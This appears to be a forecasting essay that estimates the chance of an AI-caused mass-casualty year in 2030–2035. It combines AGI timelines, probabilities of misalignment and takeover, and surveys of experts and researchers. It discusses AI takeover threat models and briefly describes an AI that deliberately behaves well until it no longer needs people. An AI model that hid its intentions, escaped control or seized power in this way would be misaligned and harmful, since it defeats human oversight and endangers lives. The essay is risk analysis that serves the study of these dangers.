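The delay matters most for the short forecast, because half of its probability is in 2027. If AI arrives that year, a two-year delay puts the deaths it causes in 2029, just before the window, and a three-year delay puts them in 2030, just inside it. The probability jumps from 36% to 83% partly because the calculation gives every AI exactly the same delay. With a delay of two and a half years, as in *AI 2027*, the probability is about 60%.

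The long-tailed delay is more realistic, and it brings the probabilities under Metaculus and the short forecast close together, at 23% and 27%. For a quarter of AIs the delay is longer than ten years, so they can't cause a mass-casualty year before 2035 under any of the three forecasts. This lowers the risk for 2030–2035 but doesn't make those AIs safer.

For Metaculus and the short forecast, the window's figure equals its share of the risk if AGI is certain to arrive eventually. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. If AGI never arrives in the remaining 20% of cases, the window's 7.6% is 9.5% of the arrivals that could cause a mass-casualty year, so its risk share is slightly higher than the table suggests.

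### What happens when a forecast moves earlier

Suppose a forecast keeps its shape but moves earlier by d years. The new chance of arrival by date t is the old chance by date t + d, so the window's figure becomes F(2035 − L + d) − F(2030 − L + d). When d is small, F(t + d) is roughly F(t) + d × f(t), where f(t) is now the chance of arrival per year around date t. Subtracting the old figure from the new one leaves:

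change in the window's figure ≈ d × [f(2035 − L) − f(2030 − L)]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that shifts into the window from later years, and the second is the probability that shifts out of it to the years before 2030. The probability for 2030–2035 rises if more shifts in than out.

With no delay, the Metaculus curve rises by 4.2 percentage points a year at the start of 2035 and 9.5 at the start of 2030. If the whole forecast moved half a year earlier, the formula gives a change of 0.5 × (4.2 − 9.5), or −2.7 points. Recalculating F directly gives the same answer:

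| | Original forecast | Half a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before 2030 | 41.9% | 46.6% |
| Arrival in 2030–2035 | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| Arrival before 2035 | 67.6% | 69.7% |

At an m × q of 10%, the risk by 2035 rises from 6.8% to 7.0%, while the risk inside the window falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. The formula is less accurate for larger moves. For a move of a full year, it gives a change of −5.3 points, but the true change is −4.5 points because the curve becomes flatter in November 2030.

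If m, q and the delay stay the same, moving an AGI forecast earlier cannot lower the total risk by 2035, but it can raise or lower the risk between 2030 and 2035. It lowers that risk for the Metaculus forecast, because the most dangerous period moves to before 2030, and raises it for forecasts that put most of their probability after 2035.

LEAP's forecast is one of these, and Todd found that experts had expected AI to progress too slowly. If all the panel's dates should be five years earlier, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by mid-2034 and a 40% chance by mid-2045. Drawing a straight line from May 2026 then gives a 9% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, a 12% chance that it arrives in the window, and a 79% chance that it arrives later or never. The chance for the window was 8% before this change, so the window's risk increases by more than half.

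Real forecasts sometimes change shape when they move. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. It also reports that both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, which was close to a pure shift. But by the middle of 2026, the median had moved earlier by more than two years, and the first quartile had moved less. When the shape changes, recalculating the window from the new quartiles is better than using the formula.

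### If early AI is more dangerous

So far m has been the same for every arrival date. In the middle falling schedule, m is lower the later AI arrives. With that schedule and a q of 60%, m × q is 12% if AI arrives before 2030, 9% if it arrives in the window and 6% if it arrives later.

The delay determines which of these values apply to the window. With a two-year delay and the Metaculus forecast, AI that arrives in 2028 or 2029 has 20.2% of the probability and an m × q of 12%. AI that arrives from 2030 through 2032 has 17.2% of the probability and an m × q of 9%. The risk for the window is therefore:

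0.202 × 12% + 0.172 × 9% = 4.0%

A constant m of 15% gives 3.4%.

| Delay | Window risk, constant m | Window risk, falling m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 2 years | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 years | 4.3% | 5.3% |

If there is no delay between an AI's arrival and the deaths it causes, the schedule makes no difference to the 2030–2035 window, because every AI that causes deaths in the window also arrives in it. As the delay grows, a larger share of those deaths comes from AI that arrived before 2030.

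The effect on other periods is larger. With a two-year delay, the risk before 2030 rises from 1.9% to 2.6%, and the risk after the window falls from 3.7% to 2.7%. This assumes that all the "later or never" probability represents late arrival. The total hardly changes, but the window's share of it rises from 37% to 43%.

Because m falls over time, an earlier forecast makes some arrivals more dangerous as well as moving them to earlier years. For example, m is 20% for an AI that arrives in December 2029 and 15% for one that arrives in January 2030. This sudden step is unrealistic, but a smooth schedule has the same effect more gradually.

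### If 2030 arrives without a mass-casualty year

For Metaculus with a two-year delay and an m × q of 10%, the window's risk, given that no mass-casualty year has happened before 2030, is:

3.7% ÷ (100% − 2.2%) = 3.8%

Even with an m × q of 30%, the risk rises only from 11.2% to 12.0%. The short forecast with no delay has one of the largest changes, from 4.5% to 5.8%, because at that m × q it gives a 22% chance of a mass-casualty year before 2030.

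Reaching 2030 without a mass-casualty year would also be weak evidence that AI is less dangerous than people feared. Suppose a forecaster considers 1%, 10% and 30% equally likely values of m × q, which average 13.7%. Under the Metaculus forecast with a two-year delay, the chance of reaching 2030 without a mass-casualty year is 99.8%, 97.8% and 93.5% respectively. Reweighting the values by these chances lowers the average only to 13.3%, because even the 30% value implies just a 6.5% chance of a mass-casualty year before 2030.

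People would learn much more from knowing whether AGI had arrived. Keeping the two-year delay and an m × q of 10%, the 3.7% for the window comes from three cases:

- General AI has not arrived by 2030. This has a 58% chance. An arrival in the next three years then has a 30% chance, so the risk for the window is 3.0%.
- It arrived in 2028 or 2029, which has a 20% chance. If this AI is going to cause a mass-casualty year, it will do so in the window, and the risk is the full 10%.
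- It arrived before 2028, which has a 22% chance. Under a fixed delay, a dangerous AI would already have acted, so the risk is zero.

A forecast of 3.7% made in 2026 could therefore become 3% or 10% in January 2030 without anyone having made a mistake.

The zero in the last case results from the fixed delay and shouldn't reassure anyone. With the long-tailed delay, an AI that arrived at the start of 2028 has a 37.5% chance of acting within two years if it ever acts. Two quiet years would reduce the chance that it ever causes a mass-casualty year from 10% to 6.5%, and the chance that it does so in the window would be 2.8%. An AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which deliberately behaves well until it no longer needs people, would look as safe during those two years as one that really was.

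### Adding a deliberate slowdown

Several people who expect powerful AI soon want to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In an interview, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, proposed that AI companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own AI going wrong. Christiano also thinks we should probably slow down now, so that people have time to build the security and governance needed to stop AI development later if necessary (80,000 Hours, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*,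 2026).

LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030. This isn't the same as a 50% chance of a slowdown, because a company could keep training the restricted model and using it internally. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. Some panellists thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

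A slowdown also has to start before the AI arrives. The experts gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028, and the short forecast puts half of all arrivals before then. The table therefore assumes a 25% chance of a slowdown that starts in time and delays every arrival by two years. It uses the short forecast and a two-year gap between arrival and deaths.

| Chance of a two-year slowdown | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later or never |
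|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 25% | 38% | 47% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 58% | 18% |
| Certain | 0% | 79% | 21% |

At an m × q of 10%, a 25% chance of a slowdown raises the risk inside the 2030–2035 window from 3.6% to 4.7%, but slightly lowers the total risk by 2035, from 8.6% to 8.4%. The slowdown mostly postpones catastrophes from 2029 to 2031, which moves them into the window but gives the people who would have died in 2029 two more years of life.

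This calculation leaves out the main purpose of slowing down, which is to make the AI safer. If a two-year slowdown were certain, m × q would have to fall from 10% to about 4.6% for the window's risk to stay at 3.6%. The total risk by 2035 would then also be 3.6%, less than half of what it was. The falling schedule for m can't show this benefit because it uses the same m for every arrival before 2030. An AI delayed from 2027 to 2029 is treated as just as dangerous, even if people spent those two years entirely on safety. Judging whether a slowdown is worthwhile therefore requires a separate estimate of its effect on m.

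The adjustment is right for the short forecast because Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no slowdown. Metaculus forecasters predict when general AI will arrive, without that assumption, so they should already have allowed for government action. Applying the 25% chance of a slowdown to Metaculus as well would raise the 2030–2035 figure from 37% to 41%, but would probably count some of the slowdown twice. For LEAP, even if a two-year slowdown were certain, the figure would fall only from 7.6% to 7.1%.

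### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table starts from the Metaculus forecast, a two-year delay, a constant m of 15% and a q of 60%, which together give a 3.4% risk for the window. Each row changes only one of these inputs.

| Input | Range | Window risk | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment and takeover (m) | 3% to 40% | 0.7% to 9.0% | 13 |
| Arrival forecast (f) | LEAP, short or Metaculus | 0.7% to 3.4% | 5 |
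| Chance that a takeover includes a mass-casualty year (q) | 30% to 90% | 1.7% to 5.1% | 3 |
| Delay (g) | Long-tailed, or fixed at none to 3 years | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2 |
| How m depends on the arrival date | Constant or falling | 3.4% to 4.0% | 1.2 |
| Two-year slowdown | No chance or 25% | 3.4% to 3.7% | 1.1 |

The chance of misalignment and takeover, m, affects the result far more than any other input. For this question, improving the estimate of m is therefore more useful than refining an AGI timeline.

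The ranking of the inputs by importance depends on which forecast is used. With the short forecast, increasing the fixed delay from zero to three years changes the 2030–2035 risk from 1.4% to 7.5%, a factor of 5.5, which makes the delay the second most important input. With the LEAP forecast, the delay hardly matters if the curve is a straight line, but the unknown shape of the early part of the curve does matter.

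Estimates of m also vary, even when one well-informed person gives them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In November he said the chance of a takeover was something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could. The figures have different conditions, so they don't show that his estimate rose between September and November. But someone looking for a value of m could reasonably use either, and would get very different answers.

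Two of his other figures give a direct estimate of m. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the first, the chance of a takeover in the following year. In the interview with Patel, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Dividing 10% by a third gives an m of about 30%, between the middle and high levels. This estimate is rough because the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown and the 10% may not, and because a superintelligence that appeared near the end of the year might take over in the next one.

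Setting all the inputs to their extremes widens the range to between 0.04% and 30%. The low figure comes from LEAP with the long-tailed delay and the low values of m and q, and the high figure from the short forecast with a three-year delay and the high values. Neither combination is absurd, because people who expect AI soon often also expect it to be hard to control.

Because of that connection, it is safer to calculate the risk under each view and then average the results than to average the inputs first. Suppose a forecaster thinks two views are equally likely to be right. One combines the short forecast with an m × q of 20%, and the other combines LEAP with an m × q of 5%. With a two-year delay, the window's risk is 7.2% under the first view and 0.4% under the second, an average of 3.8%. Averaging the two timelines and the two values of m × q first gives only 2.7%.

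### Common mistakes

If general AI were certain to arrive on the Metaculus median date, a mass-casualty year zero to three years later would always fall between 2030 and 2035, so the window's share would be 100%. The forecast covers a range of dates, and the actual shares are 26% to 48%.

A forecast can have its median inside the window and still give a lower chance of arrival there than Metaculus does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If each date is placed in the middle of its year, the chance of arrival in 2030–2035 is about 17%, because so much of the probability is spread over the following decade.

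**Using the most likely year.** *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. Someone who treated that date as certain and added a two-year delay would put the mass-casualty year in 2029 and conclude that there was no risk in 2030–2035.

A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time can end even earlier than the most likely final date. A commenter made this point in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each most likely takes two months but can take much longer, so that the average is four. Adding up the most likely times gives 20 months, but at least one step will very likely be slow. If the steps are independent and their lengths follow a gamma distribution, a common long-tailed curve, the most likely total is 38 months and the median is 39. One of AI 2027's authors replied that the team had meant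 only the most likely year for its AI milestone, so the problem may not apply to that date, but it does apply when readers take dates from the story one event at a time.

With the short forecast, leaving out a two-year delay lowers the window's figure from 36% to 15%, because deaths from AI that arrives in 2028 and 2029 are then counted as happening before 2030. Using Alexander's estimate of the "diffusion gap" for L would be the opposite mistake. That gap is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Employers' hiring decisions, staff training and regulations account for much of that time. An AI trying to seize power might need access to computers, factories or weapons, but it wouldn't need to be doing half of the world's office work first.

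## Checking the result against direct forecasts of AI catastrophe

With the Metaculus arrival dates, a two-year delay and the middle values of m and q, the chain gives a 3.4% risk of a mass-casualty year in 2030–2035. Some forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI disaster directly. None of them forecast this exact event over the same five years, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared with the 3.4%, and the conversion can change a figure severalfold.

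### Small disasters

In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

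Multiplying those last two figures by the experts' 62% gives an unconditional chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If the cumulative probability rises in straight lines from zero in June 2026 through the middle of each of those years, the chance is 11% before 2030, 18% in the 2030–2035 window and 33% from 2035 to 2050, leaving a 38% chance of no such event by 2050. The window accounts for 29% of the total probability of an event by 2050. The yearly chance is highest between mid-2031 and mid-2035, at almost 4%, and about half that afterwards.

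The experts expect serious AI accidents in the early 2030s, but their forecast is weak evidence about whether AI will kill 1% of humanity. One large plane crash could pass the threshold of 50 deaths, while 1% of humanity is 83 million people, about 1.7 million times as many. An event could also qualify through financial loss alone, with no deaths. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons, and none of these requires an AI with goals of its own.

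The dates also suggest that panellists who put half of the harm events before 2035 mostly had systems weaker than AGI in mind, because the same panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A small disaster might make a large one less likely if it frightened governments into acting.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was an earlier and more elaborate exercise. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their answers over four stages, with prizes for good written explanations. A summary by Hadshar and the institute gives the median chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

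| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Any event that meets this definition would include a mass-casualty year. If 10% of people die in five years, at least 2% die in one of them. Even if the 10% includes the nearly 4% who would have died anyway, the remaining 6% averages more than 1% a year.

Subtracting the 2030 figure from the 2050 figure leaves 0.72% for superforecasters and 4.65% for experts, spread over twenty years. The share that falls in 2030–2035 depends on how we assume the risk is distributed over those twenty years.

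| Assumed risk from 2030 to 2050 | Superforecasters, 2030–2035 | AI experts, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at the pre-2030 yearly level and rises steadily | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| The same every year | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Comes early, in the same proportions as LEAP's small disasters | 0.26% | 1.7% |

The steady rise is probably closest to what the forecasters had in mind in 2022, because superforecasters saw almost no risk before 2030 and a thirtyfold jump on 1 January of that year would be strange. Someone who now expects AGI sooner than they did has more reason to put the risk early.

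Subtracting one median from another can also give a figure that nobody forecast. Suppose three people give 1%, 2% and 5% for a catastrophe before 2030, and 2%, 10% and 6% for one before 2035. The medians are 2% and 6%, and subtracting them gives 4% for the years between. But the three people's figures for those years are 1%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 1%. The safe method is to subtract within each person's answers before taking the median, but few published summaries include the data needed to do this.

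Nobody can yet say which group was more accurate about catastrophe. Both gave at least a 99.6% chance of reaching 2030 without one, so four years without a catastrophe barely favour either group. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that no one has tested them over decades. The forecasts ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same institute surveyed the LEAP experts three years later, and they still underestimated AI progress, so the tournament's forecasters probably did too.

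In a follow-up survey, participants gave one probability of human extinction by 2100 overall and another assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The assumption raised the superforecasters' figure from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Doubt that AGI would arrive in time therefore explains some of the tournament's low numbers. If the forecasts for the death of 10% of humanity rose in the same proportions, they would be about 9% for superforecasters and 36% for experts, which happen to equal the middle and high values of m × q. I put little weight on the 36%, because LEAP's median expert gave only 10% by 2100 when told to assume rapid progress.

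Some of the arguments made in the tournament also apply less to a threshold lower than extinction. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find and kill them. This is a good argument against extinction, but it has almost no bearing on whether an AI kills one person in a hundred.

### A million deaths in one year

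In October 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave 10% for AI, 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

The six individual answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. A simple average would have given 17%, nearly twice as high. One member said their own answer varied between 0.2% and 20%.

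The event is also much broader than a takeover. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would have counted under AI, biological weapons and war. The member who answered 40% added the cases with and without superintelligence. The case without it contributes 12 of the 40 percentage points, mostly from wars and misuse.

The other 28 points also include wars and misuse. The member gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving. At the middle values of m and q, that would produce 3.6 points from takeovers (0.4 × 9%), so a reader who mistook the whole 40% for takeover risk would overstate it about elevenfold.

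### From one death toll to another

No rule determines how much the probability should fall as the death toll rises from one million to 83 million. One approach is to assume that every tenfold increase in the death toll divides the probability by the same factor, as it does for many natural disasters.

LEAP's answers give a rough value for that factor. The median expert gives a 62% probability to an event that kills 50 people by 2050. For an event that kills 10% of humanity, the median is 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. Going from 50 deaths to 830 million, or 10% of humanity, takes 7.2 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase divides the probability by 1.4 under rapid progress and 1.8 under slow progress. Going from one million deaths to 83 million takes 1.9 tenfold increases, which divides the probability by about 2 under rapid progress and 3 under slow progress.

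In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters implied that the probability falls much more steeply as the death toll rises. They gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The probability therefore fell by a factor of 3.2 for a tenfold increase in deaths. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 9 between one million and 83 million deaths. Some of the steeper fall is probably due to the damage thresholds, which differ by a factor of 200. The Metaculus questions did exclude harm that a person had ordered, which LEAP's did not.

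At a constant yearly rate, Samotsvety's forecast of 10% over ten years is equivalent to 5% over five. Dividing that by 2 to 9 gives a 0.5% to 2.5% probability of a mass-casualty year between 2030 and 2035, which still includes misuse.

But takeovers may not follow such a rule. An AI that kills people to secure its position might kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone, with few outcomes in between. The chances of takeover deaths passing one million, 83 million and 830 million could then be almost equal, and the right factor would be close to 1.

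### Metaculus and the missing reward

Metaculus asks forecasters when an AI catastrophe will happen, if one does. It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, caused mainly by the use of AI. In 2024 and early 2025, the median forecast stayed between 2035 and 2037, and the most likely years were 2027 to 2030.

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety quoted Metaculus as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, with half of that chance falling by 2035. Spreading that half evenly from October 2024 gives 1.2% for the 2030–2035 window. By early 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 33% chance that world population would fall by 10% from any cause, and a 40% chance that AI would be responsible if it did. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of an AI-caused fall, or about 3% for the window with the same timing. Both window figures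 should be a little lower, because the forecast dates peak before 2030 and an even spread ignores that.

Forecasters' individual answers varied very widely. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 52% for the 33% figure, and from 15% to 75% for the 40% figure.

Forecasts on other Metaculus questions are hard to reconcile. In early 2025 forecasters gave a 50% existential risk if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and they gave AGI close to a 50% chance of arriving by then. Together these imply a risk of about 24% from early AGI alone. Yet forecasters put the chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at 2%. This twelvefold gap more likely arose because different people answered the two questions than because existential risk can include permanent loss of control without mass death.

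Forecasters have little reason to make such answers consistent, since nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. People who wrongly dismiss the possibility can be rewarded for each year that extinction doesn't happen, which lowers published probabilities.

People have tried two ways around the problem. One is a question that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, set up on the play-money market Manifold. It closes before anyone knows the answer, so traders gain or lose only from changes in the price. In early 2025 its price implied a 13% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, compared with 5% on an ordinary Manifold question about the same event. The higher price might be free of the bias, or it might reflect the opinions of Yudkowsky's readers. Either way, a trader in such a market profits by guessing what later traders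 will think.

The Persuasion Tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. Their lower figure deserves more weight if people who predict others' answers well also predict real events well, but there were only five people in this group. And superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often talked to one another.

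The lack of a reward for being right affects forecasts of a 1% death toll less than forecasts of extinction, because most forecasters would survive to be rewarded. They might still have to wait decades, and they might not care much about their scores by then.

### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risk, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, including a 21.5% chance for "dangerous capabilities".

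These numbers look far higher than anyone else's, mainly because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or civilisation-scale intangible harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, so an expert could give a high probability while expecting nobody to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on the harm easiest to picture, and that the levels of harm may not be equivalent across areas.

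Comparison with LEAP suggests that the intangible harms, or very indirect causes, account for much of the total. LEAP used the same $100 billion threshold and a far lower death threshold, but its median expert still gave only about a 16% chance of AI causing harm of any kind on that scale by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' figures are also higher because they report averages, while LEAP reports medians.

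The 24 risk categories overlap heavily. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and malfunctions, so an AI-designed pathogen could belong both there and under weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the 24 risks as if they were independent. With 18 at 10% and six at 5%, that would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030.

The study also ends in late 2030, less than a year into the 2030–2035 window. It shows that many experts assume AI will cause serious harm within a few years, but it can't give a probability for a mass-casualty year in that window.

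### What individual researchers have said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how this brought researchers' private odds of catastrophe to a much larger audience. Many of these estimates have no time frame, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction and the 25% chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate is also not tied to a specific event.

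Three researchers gave forecasts that specify both an event and a period. Paul Christiano published his figures in September (Christiano (2026), *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*) and discussed the subject again in lectures and a podcast in November. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post in which he backed Coxon's concerns. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a figure in a 2026 online discussion of the survey of AI safety leaders.

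| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control to AI | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

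Christiano's three-year period ends in September 2029, so his figures bear on 2030–2035 only if some deaths come after the takeover. If deaths follow takeover by two years, takeovers from January 2028 onwards count. His two September figures leave 11% for the second and third years together, or 5.5% a year, which makes about 9% for the 20 months from January 2028 to September 2029. Multiplying by a q of 60% gives a 5.6% chance of a mass-casualty year in the window, not counting any takeover after September 2029.

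His November remark appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), where Christiano adds that the risk would be well above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. The change since September may be smaller than it looks, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. But he also described the recent evidence, including METR's report on Anthropic, as a large update on how quickly AI could advance, so some increase is likely.

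In the November lectures, which 80,000 Hours republished, he called the risk of takeover within three years "high" but declined to put a number on it, saying that no model or comparable past event could supply one. He defined takeover as AI systems controlling what happens on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, which implies that even he puts q well below 1. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that either kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Only the first of those outcomes is mass death, and the magazine describes such early dates as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

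Shlegeris was asked about extinction but answered about takeover, giving a 35% chance within ten years. He also said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of how many people a takeover would kill, which put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. Together these imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction. If the takeover risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance for any five of them is half of 35%, or 17.5%. Multiplying that by a q of 60% gives about a 10% chance of a mass-casualty year in those five years.

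Hubinger forecasts the most extreme event, everyone dying, so his 10% is a minimum for the probability of anything milder. If everyone dies within ten years, at least a tenth of humanity must die in one of those years. Spreading his 10% evenly over the ten years gives over 5% for 2030 to 2035. He didn't exclude misuse, although the rest of his post is about the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he rated the risk from existing models as low, so nearly all of his 10% must come from systems that don't exist yet.

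Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction is hard to reach with values from the middle of the ranges. If a takeover leads to extinction 25% of the time, reaching 10% requires a 40% chance of takeover, the high level of m, even if superintelligence is certain to arrive in time. Either Hubinger thinks takeover is about that likely, or he thinks it is much more likely to cause extinction than Greenblatt thinks.

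### Where the calculation and the direct forecasts disagree

The next table lists the figures that can be converted to the 2030–2035 window. The conversion spreads each forecast's probability evenly over its period, which is 2030–2050 for the tournament and the years up to 2035 for Metaculus. The last column adjusts for differences in death toll, using a factor of 1 to 3.2 for each tenfold difference, or a q of 60% for Shlegeris.

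| Forecast | Share of the original event in 2030–2035 | Rough equivalent for a mass-casualty year |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament superforecasters | 0.18% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Persuasion Tournament AI experts | 1.2% | 1.2–3.7% |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 1.2% | 1.2–3.9% |
| Samotsvety | 5% | 0.5–5% |
| Hubinger | Over 5% | Over 5% |
| Shlegeris | 17% | 10% |

The calculated 3.4% is near the top of the range that the groups' forecasts imply, and below what the individual researchers' forecasts imply. The groups' figures should be even lower, because they all include some misuse.

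Arrival dates account for a large part of this. When the chain uses the LEAP experts' own dates with the middle values of m and q, the risk for the window falls to 0.7%. The same experts' direct forecasts for the death of 10% of humanity, spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, give 0.2% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, so the two methods agree well for this panel. At the high end, the short forecast with a two-year delay and an m × q of 30% gives 11%, close to Shlegeris's forecast.

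Differences in dates can't explain the whole gap. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and the median expert still put only 4% on an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The middle values of m and q give 9%. The higher death toll in LEAP's question might account for some of that difference, but the experts also seem to think people would stop a dangerous AI more often than the middle values imply. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions disagreed with him on the same point.

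Another possible cause is that the calculation combines opinions that no single person holds. The dates come from Metaculus, m largely from Carlsmith, and q from Greenblatt's guesses. A typical Metaculus forecaster might accept the dates but reject these values of m and q, and would then give a direct forecast well below 3.4%.

The direct forecasts may also be too low, because small probabilities are hard to judge without breaking them into parts. Someone who feels that an event is very unlikely has no obvious way to choose between 0.1% and 1%. The Samotsvety member whose estimate swung between 0.2% and 20% was open about this difficulty. Breaking the question into parts introduces its own biases, so a two- or threefold difference between the methods is no reason to reject either.

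Agreement among the worried researchers is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them know one another and rely on the same arguments. *Mother Jones* points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, whose views on AI timelines have been among the most influential. Eli Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's estimates as well as to *AI 2027*. The superforecasters are also a small social group, so their agreement on low forecasts is weaker evidence too.

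All the group forecasts predate METR's November 2026 report. Since then, Zvi Mowshowitz has called loss of control during 2027 unlikely but realistically possible. If Metaculus and LEAP forecasters answered again today, their estimates of total risk would probably be higher. Their estimates for 2030–2035 might not be, because the AI 2027 team's new dates are so early that much of the added risk would fall before 2030, unless the AI waited a few years before killing anyone.
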